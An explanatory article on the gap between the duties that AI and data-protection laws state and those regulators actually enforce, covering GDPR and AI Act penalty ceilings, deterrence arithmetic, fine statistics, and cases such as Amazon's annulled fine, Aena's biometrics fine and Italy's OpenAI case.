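# The gap between stated and enforced priorities in AI regulation

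## How a stated duty becomes an enforced one

The gap between stated and enforced priorities in AI regulation is the difference between the duties that laws and official guidance place on companies and those that regulators enforce. Laws on data and AI contain dozens of duties, such as assessing risks in writing before using personal data, testing a model, securing it and reporting accidents. A duty can remain in law for years without any authority enforcing it. The record of investigations, orders and fines therefore shows which duties regulators have enforced, information that the legal text lacks. That record is also relevant to the newest rules, the catastrophic-risk provisions, which address rare but very large harms from AI. The European Union and California have both enacted such provisions, and regulators have only begun to apply them.

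Stated priority means the weight that a law or guidance gives a duty in its text. The most convenient measure is the penalty ceiling, the largest fine a regulator may impose for breaking the duty. Another is whether the text is binding. Enforced priority means the weight the duty gets in practice, as shown by investigations, orders, fines and the confidential instructions that bank examiners send to banks. An enforcement action here means any formal step by a regulator against a firm, from a binding order to a fine. A request for information, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers, comes before that stage.

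The American jurist Roscoe Pound drew much the same distinction in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". He contrasted the rules that supposedly govern people's dealings with the rules that govern them in fact. One of his examples was the "third degree". The textbooks held that the law protected a prisoner from questioning before trial, but police and prosecutors routinely questioned some suspects harshly, and sometimes brutally. A rich man suspected of an antitrust offence had a lawyer and received the protection the textbooks described. In *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation of the article with a commentary, Decoux picks out three causes that Pound gave for the gap: legal thinking cut off from social change, legislation too rigid for the cases that came up, and slow, expensive courts and administration. Pound wrote mostly about courts that bent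 rules they disliked. In the regulation of data and AI, a rule can also remain intact but go unenforced because the authority responsible has too few staff.

### Three sets of rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. In each member state, a national data protection authority enforces it and can order an organisation to change what it does with data, fine it, or do both. Article 35 requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, a duty that closely resembles what AI laws now require. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, blames fragmentation across 27 countries for slowing GDPR enforcement, and notes that critics have faulted some authorities for thin resources and inconsistent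 application.

American bank regulators took up the testing of models earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, covers quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates, for instance to value a portfolio or run a stress test. Under the guidance, banks should generally have models checked by people with no stake in them, and should review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, and addressed the letter to its own examiners for use with every banking organisation it supervises. The letter names no penalty. Any force such guidance has reaches banks through the examiners, whose work is confidential. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

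The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and is binding law. It covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the worst uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

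National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 places additional systemic-risk duties on providers of the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave), assess and reduce risks at the level of the whole Union, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024).

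The obligations on general-purpose models are an unusually clear case of law without enforcement. Christoph dates them to August 2025 and the AI Office's formal powers to 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Office could only engage with providers informally. The law firm CMS says fines were delayed to give providers time to adapt. The absence of fines in that year therefore doesn't show how well the companies behaved or how determined the regulator was.

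### What the penalty ceilings rank

Legislators ranked these duties before regulators enforced them, by setting higher maximum fines for some than for others. The table gives the maximum fines in the GDPR and the AI Act. For a large company, the maximum is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

| Rule | What the company did | Share of worldwide annual turnover | Fixed amount |
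|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 83(4) | Failed in its duties on impact assessment or security | 2% | €10 million |
| GDPR, Article 83(5) | Broke the basic principles, people's rights or the rules on transfers abroad | 4% | €20 million |
| GDPR, Article 83(6) | Defied a regulator's order | 4% | €20 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Engaged in a prohibited practice | 7% | €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Broke the rules for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties | 3% | €15 million |
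| SR 11-7 | Managed its models poorly | none named | none named |

The GDPR figures come from Article 83 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title. A company that skips its impact assessment faces half the maximum fine of one that processes data with no legal basis. Regulators can get around this ranking in two ways. First, secure handling of data is both a specific duty in the lower tier and a basic principle in the upper tier, so an authority that finds poor security can often charge a company under both. Second, if an authority orders a company to carry out an impact assessment and the company ignores the order, the maximum fine doubles to 4%.

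The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices under Article 99(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Member states must write the detailed penalty rules and may include warnings and non-monetary measures, under Article 99(1), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII Penalties*. The Commission directly fines providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 101* caps those fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million. An employer that uses emotion recognition on its staff therefore risks more than twice the share of turnover that a developer risks by leaving its most capable model untested. Legislators may have had a reason for this other than indifference to large harms, since a very heavy fine is harder to justify when a duty is vague. A ban is fairly clear, while a duty to "assess and mitigate"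 leaves room for honest disagreement about how much is enough.

Maximum fines also don't capture all the weight the law gives a duty. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For a company that depends on one model for its income, this could cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

The 3% ceiling on fines in Article 101 applies equally to a provider that ignores a request for information, supplies misleading answers or refuses access to its model, so on paper a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Article 101 contains no lower tier for these failures, although Christoph gives a figure of 1% for ignored requests and refused access.

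### From breach to payment

Five steps separate a breach from a paid fine: detection, investigation, decision, appeal and payment. A case can end at any of them.

Detection depends heavily on what outsiders can see. Regulators learn of breaches from complaints, the press, other authorities and the companies themselves. When GDPR authorities set a fine, they must consider how they learned of the infringement and whether the company reported it. Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the national market surveillance authority. Complaints expose some breaches better than others. Someone who asks a company for a copy of her data will notice if it doesn't reply, but hardly anyone outside the company can know that it never wrote an impact assessment, or that it ran only half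 the required safety tests.

At the investigation stage, the AI Office can ask for documents, evaluate a model through technical access that may include source code, and then require the provider to act. A provider can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company promises to change its conduct and the investigation closes without a formal finding of infringement. Such a case may change what a company does without adding to the number of fines.

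Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. Data protection authorities weigh factors including the gravity and duration of the breach, intent, past infringements and cooperation, and they may choose an order instead of a fine. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how far, authorities may fine public bodies, so an absence of fines against a country's ministries may only mean that its law doesn't allow them.

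The fined party can then go to court. The GDPR guarantees an effective judicial remedy against a fine, and under the AI Act the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase fines imposed by the Commission. Payment comes last, and a long appeal may delay it until years after the breach.

Cases can drop out at every step between a breach and a paid fine. Suppose that companies breach a duty 1,000 times in a year. The regulator learns of 100 breaches, investigates 40 and imposes 10 fines. Courts uphold 8 of the fines, and companies pay 7. Only 0.7% of all breaches then lead to a paid fine, although the regulator investigated 40% of those it knew about.

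Somebody who sees only the ten fines cannot work backwards to the rest. Here are three more invented situations, each with ten fines in a year:

| Situation | Breaches | Breaches the regulator knows of | Fines | Chance that a breach leads to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies mostly comply | 20 | 16 | 10 | 50% |
| Detection is poor | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| The regulator is unwilling to act | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 1% |

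A company deciding whether to comply faces the same 1% chance of a fine whether the regulator fails to detect breaches or is unwilling to pursue them. But the two problems need different remedies. Inspections and reporting duties help a regulator find breaches, but they do little if it already knows of 800 and lacks the staff, money or political backing to pursue them.

An observer needs evidence from outside the list of fines to tell the situations apart. Auditors who check a random sample of companies can estimate the number of breaches. Registers of complaints and incidents establish the minimum that the regulator knew. Counts of GDPR fines are the most plentiful data available, but they cover only the fourth column. A low count could also mean that the regulator enforces the duty strictly by other means, as bank examiners may do in letters that the public never sees.

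### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker worked out what the odds at the end of this chain should do to behaviour. In an essay that first appeared in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant the analysis to cover white-collar crime and tax evasion as well as robbery and murder, so the step from offenders to companies is a short one. His formula for the expected utility of an offence is:

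EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. The probability p is the share of all offences that end in conviction. For a regulated company, the equivalent is the chance that a breach ends in a paid fine. If the company is neutral about risk, so that it cares only about averages, the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. With Y measured against what the company would earn by complying, the breach pays whenever that number is positive. A fine therefore deters when its probability times its size exceeds the gain:

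p × f > Y

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion must finish a set of risk evaluations before it releases a model. The highest fine under Article 101 is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the developer puts the chance of paying such a fine at 5%, the expected fine is €30 million. If finishing the evaluations would delay the release and cost €100 million in lost revenue, the developer does better, on average, by releasing early. Finishing them first would be the better choice only if the chance of the fine exceeded 100/600, or about 17%.

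For the overall chance of payment to reach 17%, each of the five steps from detection to payment would have to succeed about 70% of the time, assuming all were equally likely to succeed. Delay raises the required chance, because the developer collects its gain at once but pays the fine after the appeal. With a four-year wait and an 8% annual discount rate, a €600 million fine is worth about €441 million today, and the required chance rises to about 23%.

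The necessary chance of a fine also depends on the ceiling. For this developer and this gain, the 7% ceiling for prohibited practices would lower that chance to about 7%, while the GDPR's 2% ceiling for impact assessments would raise it to 25%. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to exceed €2 billion, a tenth of turnover, which is more than either law allows.

Becker's theory favours catching few offenders and fining them enormously, but a statutory ceiling limits this approach. Becker reckoned that raising the chance of conviction costs society more, because it takes police, courts and equipment. A fine costs society almost nothing apart from collection, since one party's loss is another's revenue. But if the chance of a fine is lower than the gain from the offence divided by the ceiling, even the maximum fine leaves the expected penalty below the gain. GDPR authorities may consider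 the money a company made or saved through its breach when they set a fine, but the fine still cannot exceed the ceiling. Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention this factor by name.

How far real companies follow this arithmetic is uncertain. Becker showed that the answer depends on attitudes to risk. For an offender who likes risk, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its size by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for one who dislikes risk. A cautious board might therefore comply even if the chance of punishment were well below 17%, because it feared the €600 million penalty. Becker's model also has a variable for all other influences on the decision, including a person's willingness to break the law. For an AI developer, these could include the loss of customers' trust or engineers who would refuse to skip the tests. Companies do obey rules that nobody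 enforces, and the condition covers only the compliance that fines alone could produce.

The example assumes the maximum fine, which may overstate the deterrent. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, €60 million, the early release would still be profitable, even for a developer certain of being caught.

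## Which GDPR duties draw fines

European regulators mostly fine organisations for using personal data without a valid legal basis, for breaking the GDPR's general principles and for poor security. They seldom fine anyone for failing to assess risks in advance. Most of the evidence comes from the Enforcement Tracker, the law firm CMS's database of published fines. On 1 March 2026, it held 2,685 fines with complete data, worth about €6.11 billion (CMS, *Numbers and Figures*, 2026). Another 377 entries lacked an amount, a date or some other detail.

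The average fine was about €2.28 million, far more than a typical offender faces. The ten largest fines add up to €4.2 billion, more than two-thirds of the total, and without them the average drops to about €710,000. *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe* (Daigle and Khan, 2022) covers more than 900 fines issued up to December 2021. About half were below €10,000, and together these made up less than 0.5% of the total value of fines in that sample.

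Spain's authority accounts for 1,048 of the fines in the tracker, or 39%. One Spanish telecoms provider has received more than 80 fines from the authority. Italy, Romania and Poland come next, but have published fewer fines combined than Spain. Ireland's authority imposed nine of the ten largest fines, because many of the biggest technology companies have their European base there. The tenth is a Dutch fine of €290 million on Uber. Totals across the tracker therefore mostly reflect the decisions of two authorities, Spain's for the number of fines and Ireland's for their value.

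CMS doesn't claim to know why Spain leads. Some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros, and others seem to publish only the large ones. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) explains that publication is a separate penalty in some countries, and that the true number of GDPR cases is probably "significantly higher" than the tracker's. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020), in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, complained that the EU had not set up a common database of national decisions, which left researchers dependent on a law firm's collection. Private counts also differ. ISMS Forum's *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026) gives 526 penalty decisions across Europe in 2025, while CMS added 440 fines in roughly the same twelve months.

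### The ranking of violations

CMS assigns every fine to one of nine types. The most common is processing data without a sufficient legal basis, such as consent or a contract, followed closely by breaches of the general principles. Poor security ranks third, then failures to respect individuals' rights (such as the right to see their data or have it deleted), then failures to tell people how an organisation uses their data. Very few fines concern a missing data protection officer (the person who oversees compliance inside an organisation), missing contracts with processors (outside firms that handle data on someone else's behalf), or refusal to cooperate with the authority.

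The top of this ranking has hardly changed since the early years. Ruohonen and Hjerppe took 294 decisions from the tracker in September 2020 and counted the articles each one cited. Articles 5 (general principles), 6 (legal basis) and 32 (security) were the most cited, and 67% of the decisions cited Article 5, Article 6 or both. Daigle and Khan found the same top three among fines above €10,000 up to the end of 2021. Article 5 was cited in 254 fines, Article 6 in 194 and Article 32 in 140, followed by Articles 13 and 12, on informing people, with 55 and 44.

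The size of a GDPR fine depends much less on which duty a company breached than on which authority handled the case and when. In Ruohonen and Hjerppe's regression on a sample of fines, the articles cited explained only 14% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount. Adding the year, country and sector raised this to 51%, mainly because of the year and country.

A single large fine can make average amounts misleading. Daigle and Khan found that fines citing the information duties were on average more than twice as large as those citing the general principles or security, and they took this as a sign of closer scrutiny of people's rights. But their period includes Ireland's €225 million fine on WhatsApp, which CMS classes as a failure to inform and which probably makes up most of the €266 million they attribute to Article 13. Without it, the average for that article would fall from about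 €4.8 million to under €0.8 million.

### What the nine types hide

A fine can cite several articles, but CMS gives it only one type, the one that contributed most to the violation. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, still the largest under the GDPR, was for unlawful transfers of data out of Europe. None of the nine types covers transfers, so CMS files the fine under "insufficient legal basis". The Dutch fine on Uber was also for transfers, of drivers' data to the United States, but CMS files it under general principles. The two fines come to €1.49 billion, nearly a quarter of the tracker's total, but the ranking does not show that either concerned transfers.

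CMS isn't entirely consistent in how it classifies a third large case. Its list of the ten biggest fines puts TikTok's €530 million fine of May 2025 under legal basis, but its discussion of types cites an "extraordinarily high" TikTok fine from the same reporting period as one reason the average for general principles is so high. The ranking of the top two types by money therefore depends on how a lawyer classifies a handful of cases, while the ranking by number of fines is less sensitive to those judgements.

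Article 5 causes a subtler problem because almost any breach of a more specific article also breaches it. It requires data processing to be lawful, fair, transparent, limited to its purpose and secure. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025) calls it a "catch-all provision". An authority that finds a company has neither a legal basis nor a risk assessment can cite Article 5 for both failures.

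CMS counts a fine for breaking Article 35, the duty to write an impact assessment, as a breach of "general data processing principles". *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* (Saemann, Theis and colleagues, 2022) published the sorting rules, which CMS had shared with the researchers. Fines under Article 25, which requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems, go in the same category. Article 36, which obliges an organisation to consult the authority if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, falls under lack of cooperation. Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects on them, appears in none of the nine types. These four articles are the closest thing in the GDPR to the duties in AI laws, and the headline ranking gives no separate figure for any of them.

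### Counts for the preventive duties

The 294 decisions of 2020 contained no references to Article 22 and only a few to Articles 35 and 36. The tracker's *Analytics* tool can break fines down by article, but it counts a fine once for each article cited, so its totals can exceed the number of fines.

Saemann and colleagues read the summaries of all 856 fines in the tracker between July 2018 and September 2021. Two researchers coded each summary by the problems it described, and one fine could receive several codes. On a test batch of 100 fines, the two agreed very closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows some of their counts and the maximum fine for each duty.

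| Duty | GDPR article | Fines out of 856 | Maximum share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal basis | 6 | 409 | 4% |
| Protect data against attack or misuse | 32 | 186 | 2% |
| Publish a correct privacy policy | 13, 14 | 106 | 4% |
| Give people access to their data | 15 | 62 | 4% |
| Design systems for data protection | 25 | 57 | 2% |
| Cooperate with the authority | 31, 58 | 49 | 2% or 4% |
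| Report a data breach to the authority | 33 | 29 | 2% |
| Write an impact assessment | 35 | 16 | 2% |
| Appoint a data protection officer | 37 | 8 | 2% |

The GDPR sets the same maximum fine for breaches of Article 32, on security, and Article 35, on impact assessments, but authorities fined organisations almost twelve times as often under Article 32. Part of the difference arises because every organisation that holds personal data must secure it, while only those planning high-risk processing must write an assessment, so far fewer can break Article 35. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much it leaves unexplained without a count of the organisations that failed to write a required assessment.

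The coding also shows how much a single label per fine can undercount breaches of a duty. CMS reports very few fines for lack of cooperation, but Saemann and colleagues found it in 49 cases, about 6%, and the 17 references to Article 58 in Ruohonen and Hjerppe's 294 decisions give the same share. Companies that ignore the regulator have usually committed another breach first, and the fine is labelled with that earlier breach.

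Sixteen of the 856 fines, just under 2%, involved a missing impact assessment. At that rate, the tracker would now hold about 50 such fines. The real number may well be higher, since CMS's 2026 summary describes growing scrutiny of assessments, especially in cases about facial recognition and other biometric systems. But it would have to be far higher to approach the number of fines over legal basis.

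### How violations reach a regulator

The duties that draw fines are mostly those whose breach people outside the organisation can see. CMS names complaints as one of the most important practical drivers of GDPR enforcement. Unlawful video surveillance is the most common trigger for fines on hotels, restaurants and bars, and for fines on private individuals, and guests or neighbours can see the cameras. Saemann and colleagues counted 80 fines for cameras that recorded too much and 53 for cameras without a notice, compared with the 16 for missing assessments.

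The study also identified the event that started the investigation for 247 fines. In 45% of these, personal data had become public, for instance on a website. Complaints from customers and employees started 25%, complaints from companies 18%, and a report by the organisation itself 12%. These shares are rough because the summaries of about seven in ten fines included no cause, and a leaked database is more likely to be mentioned than a routine complaint. Still, nearly all the investigations with a known cause depended on an incident or on a person noticing something.

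Spain's recent figures are a more direct measure. Its data protection authority received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and opened 14 procedures on its own initiative, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more*. The authority's president, Lorenzo Cotino, said it was handling this load with the same staff and money as in earlier years. That leaves little time to look for breaches that nobody has reported.

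Security is a special case because the GDPR requires organisations to report most of their own data breaches to the authority, normally within 72 hours. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) reports an average of 443 notifications a day across Europe in the year to late January 2026, up 22% from 363. That daily figure is about the same as the number of fines of every kind that CMS added in a year. Most notifications lead to no fine, but they give regulators cases, each with a date, a cause and a list of victims. ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash* (2026) reports that Spanish proceedings over data breaches rose by 157% to 77 in 2025 and produced nearly 40% of the money fined.

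Impact assessments have no comparable channel. The duty to consult the authority under Article 36 can arise only from an assessment the organisation has written. Because outsiders can't see the document and its absence doesn't harm anyone on a particular day, regulators tend to discover that an assessment is missing while investigating something else, such as a leak or a complaint about a camera.

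This explanation fits the data well, but the data can't exclude others. Organisations may comply with Article 35 more often than with Article 6, or regulators may often find that assessments are missing and order organisations to write them instead of issuing fines.

### Fines as a share of cases

The campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints across Europe, compared fines with caseloads in the official statistics for 2018 to 2023. On average, 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine, according to its *Data Protection Day* (2025). The rate was highest in Slovakia (6.84%), followed by Bulgaria (4.19%) and Cyprus (3.12%). It was 0.26% in Ireland, 0.18% in Poland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

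This ranking of countries differs greatly from the tracker's. Poland is in the top four for number of published fines but has one of the lowest fining rates. Ireland issued nearly all the giant fines, yet it closes more than 99% of its cases without a fine.

A case in this analysis is either a complaint or an investigation that the authority began itself. Many complaints are mistaken, duplicate another or concern something the GDPR doesn't cover, so the 1.3% rate makes regulators look more lenient with proven offenders than they are. The rate also differs from the probability in Becker's formula, which is the share of all breaches that end in punishment. Unreported breaches are missing from the caseload, which makes punishment look more likely than it is. For a duty like the impact assessment, where most breaches probably go unreported, the chance of a fine could be well below 1.3%.

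noyb has an interest in the result, since it wants more fines and says that its own litigation led to almost 40% of the money fined up to 2023. Some of its comparisons are weak. It sets Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, against 3.7 million speeding tickets in the same year. But a speed camera records the offence and the proof together, and nobody knows how many drivers were speeding. noyb also criticises the Dutch authority for imposing only €1.98 million in fines in 2023 on a budget of almost €37 million. The following year the same authority fined Uber 146 times that amount. Yearly totals in a small country can turn on one decision.

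Defenders of the low rate of fines usually argue that regulators enforce the GDPR by other means. The regulation lets them issue warnings and reprimands, order an organisation to comply, and restrict or ban its data processing. CMS says the Swedish authority tends to consult and reprimand before it fines. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites Ceross's interviews with case officers at the UK's data protection regulator, which showed that limited resources shaped the regulator's priorities and that it preferred cooperation to confrontation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, counts 572 final decisions in 2025 in cross-border procedures alone, more than all the fines that CMS added in a year.

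noyb's own experience is that most cases drag on for years before they end in a settlement or a dismissal. A settlement may correct the company's conduct, or it may just close the file. Published statistics rarely allow anyone to tell which. On whether fines work better, noyb offers a survey of data protection professionals: 67.4% thought that a decision with a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would influence their own. These are opinions of people whose budgets may grow when managers worry about fines, and they are not measurements of what companies did afterwards.

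### The annulment of Amazon's fine

The Amazon case better shows what an order can achieve without a fine. In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising, then the largest GDPR fine. It also ordered the company to comply, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay. Like many cases, this one began with a complaint, which the French group La Quadrature du Net filed in May 2018, within days of the GDPR's start. A lower court upheld the whole decision in March 2025, but its effects remained suspended during the appeal (CNPD, 2025). On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the decision and sent the case back.

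The court found that the CNPD had skipped two steps. First, the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled in December 2023 that authorities may fine only organisations that acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence here means that the organisation could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. The CNPD had never examined whether Amazon met this test, and it had accepted that Amazon acted in good faith. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026), the court applied the 2023 ruling to the 2021 decision because such rulings state what the law has meant from the beginning. Second, the CNPD had moved almost automatically from finding a breach to imposing a fine, without asking whether another measure would have been more suitable.

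The court upheld the finding that Amazon could not rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the six legal bases in the GDPR, to process people's data for targeted advertising. It also confirmed that Amazon had informed people inadequately and had failed to respect their rights to see, correct and delete their data. Accounts differ on the right to object to processing. Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) lists it among the confirmed breaches, while PPC Land, which covers the judgment in more detail, reports that the court excluded it because Amazon had no chance to answer that charge during the investigation.

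By the hearing in January 2026, Amazon had switched to asking for users' consent, which the CNPD accepted as lawful, so the compliance order no longer had any purpose. In its statement on the judgment, the CNPD (2026) treats the order as its main regulatory action and says that it "has borne fruit". That describes the outcome fairly, but the cause is less certain. A court had suspended the order in December 2021, so nobody could compel Amazon to change its practice when it did. Amazon may have been reacting to the threatened fine, to other court rulings or to both. The change also came years after the complaint.

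The annulment also changed the statistics. noyb's figures imply that Luxembourg imposed about €746.4 million in fines from 2018 to 2023, nearly all of it on Amazon. The six fines the CNPD issued in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). CMS's European total rose by €487.6 million over the year, less than TikTok's fine alone, evidently because CMS had removed Amazon's fine. DLA Piper's total of €7.1 billion, which runs to January 2026, predates the annulment, and Amazon's fine probably explains most of the difference from CMS's €6.11 billion.

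Other authorities now have to show fault and weigh the alternatives before they fine a company, so each fine takes more work. In December 2025, after a similar analysis, France's highest administrative court cut a separate €32 million fine on an Amazon logistics company to €15 million. The requirement may matter most for duties whose scope is debatable. A company that skipped an impact assessment can say it honestly believed its processing was not high-risk, and the regulator must then show that the company could not have believed this. In Luxembourg, the CNPD has to decide whether Amazon was negligent by the standards of 2019 and, if so, whether a fine still makes sense now that the company complies.

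## GDPR cases on risk assessment and AI

The 16 fines that involved a missing impact assessment do not show whether regulators have ever fined an organisation for a poor assessment alone. Individual decisions can, and they also show how regulators use the related duties on consulting the regulator (Article 36), building in safeguards (Article 25) and automated decisions (Article 22).

### What the articles require

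Under Article 35, three uses of personal data always need an impact assessment: large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or biometric records, large-scale monitoring of public places, and automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned, and explain how the organisation will deal with those risks. The organisation writes the assessment itself and has no general duty to publish it or send it to the regulator.

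Under Article 36, an organisation must consult the data protection authority only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, so one that judges its own safeguards sufficient does not have to consult. The authority has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can ban the processing. In July 2025 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, answered a consultation by accepting a plan for biometric access control at premises of the Guardia Civil, a national police force. ECIJA's *Nuevo informe jurídico de la AEPD sobre el uso de biometría* (2025) describes this response as a possible turning point in the AEPD's approach to biometrics.

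Article 25 requires organisations to have safeguards suited to the risk, both when they design a system and while they run it. The law gives no checklist, and organisations may take cost and the state of technology into account. Breaches of Articles 25, 35 and 36 all carry the lower maximum fine of 2% of turnover, but a regulator can make one of them the main charge. A notice in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), lists a company that the AEPD fined €1.2 million, including €1 million for breaching Article 25 and €100,000 for lacking a legal basis under Article 6. Spanish law nonetheless classes the Article 6 breach as "very serious" and the Article 25 breach as "serious".

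### The Aena fine

The same notice contains the best evidence that a regulator can enforce a duty to assess risk separately from other duties. It lists a fine of €10,043,002 on Aena, the 51% state-owned company that runs Spain's main airports, for a single infringement of Article 35. Enforcement Tracker dates the decision to 6 November 2025 and ranks the fine 43rd of 3,042. According to CMS, the fine narrowly exceeded the previous Spanish record, a €10 million fine on Google over the legal basis for processing data and the right to have data deleted.

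Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that Aena began testing facial recognition in 2019 and that more than 62,000 passengers registered for the pilots. Passengers at eight airports, including Madrid and Barcelona, could use their faces instead of documents at security, boarding gates and bag drops.

Aena had written impact assessments, but they lacked key elements such as the risks to individuals and less invasive alternatives, including ordinary identity checks, according to Fox Rothschild's *10 Million EUR Fine Demonstrates Scope of Effort Needed for DPIAs* (2025). Aena also hadn't shown why it needed biometrics when QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scans might be enough. Its system compared each face with a central database of passengers, which the AEPD considered riskier in a leak than leaving the data under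 passengers' control. The AEPD treated the inadequate assessments as a failure to carry out a valid one, which explains why some accounts say that Aena had none.

The AEPD's fine against Aena did not depend on a data leak. In response, Aena (2025) said that no security breach had occurred, that passengers had given informed consent, and that the fine concerned a "formal obligation". The AEPD also found fault with the information passengers received, the records of their consent and how long Aena kept their data, but it did not fine Aena separately for these problems.

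The regulator, the AEPD, had known about the project for years. Aena acknowledged in January 2020 that the processing was high-risk and consulted the AEPD twice during the pilots, but didn't correct the shortcomings identified, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). Outside pressure came from Fundación Éticas, a Barcelona non-profit, which asked Aena for its assessment in June 2022, according to *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno. That September, Aena refused a request for the assessment of the system it was then introducing because the document was still in preparation, according to another ruling by the council. Aena maintains that it completed its assessments before each programme began, and the refused request may have concerned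 a later version.

PPC Land reports that Fundación Éticas and a passenger complained to the AEPD on 22 March 2023. In an opinion adopted in May 2024 on facial recognition at airports, the EDPB stressed the high risks to passengers and examined the technology under Articles 25 and 32, among others (EDPB, 2024). Aena stopped its facial recognition programme the following month. The AEPD fined Aena almost 17 months later, more than two and a half years after the complaint.

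The AEPD also suspended all of Aena's biometric processing until the company completes a valid assessment. The system was already off, so in practice the order blocks a restart, which Aena says it wants as soon as possible. This may matter more to Aena than the fine, since the company had revenue of about €5.8 billion in 2024. The 2% ceiling would have allowed a fine of roughly €115 million, and Aena's was about 9% of that.

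Aena said it would challenge the fine in court on substance, procedure and proportionality. New guidance from the regulator, the AEPD, could support its case. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the AEPD accepts in its guide of 3 December 2026 that having a card or code available doesn't by itself make biometrics unnecessary. But the AEPD also tells organisations to check and document whether a less intrusive method would work equally well, and it fined Aena largely because Aena's assessments didn't make that comparison.

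Earlier Spanish cases on biometrics combined charges over weak risk assessments with other charges. In 2021 the supermarket chain Mercadona received a €2.52 million fine for facial recognition in its shops. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* lists unlawful processing and poor transparency among the charges, along with an assessment that ignored the risks to employees. ECIJA's *Resolución sancionadora de la AEPD por uso de datos biométricos* (2024) describes a €365,000 fine over biometric time clocks, imposed for breaching Article 35 and for failing to inform staff and secure data. Aena's case is much stronger evidence because its fine rested entirely on the Article 35 charge.

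### OpenAI and Replika in Italy

No developer of generative AI has received a comparable fine. The closest is the €15 million fine that Italy's authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI. The case began with a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Garante opened it on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to its decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Within ten days it had temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered several changes instead, and OpenAI restored the service later that month with new privacy notices and an age check at sign-up.

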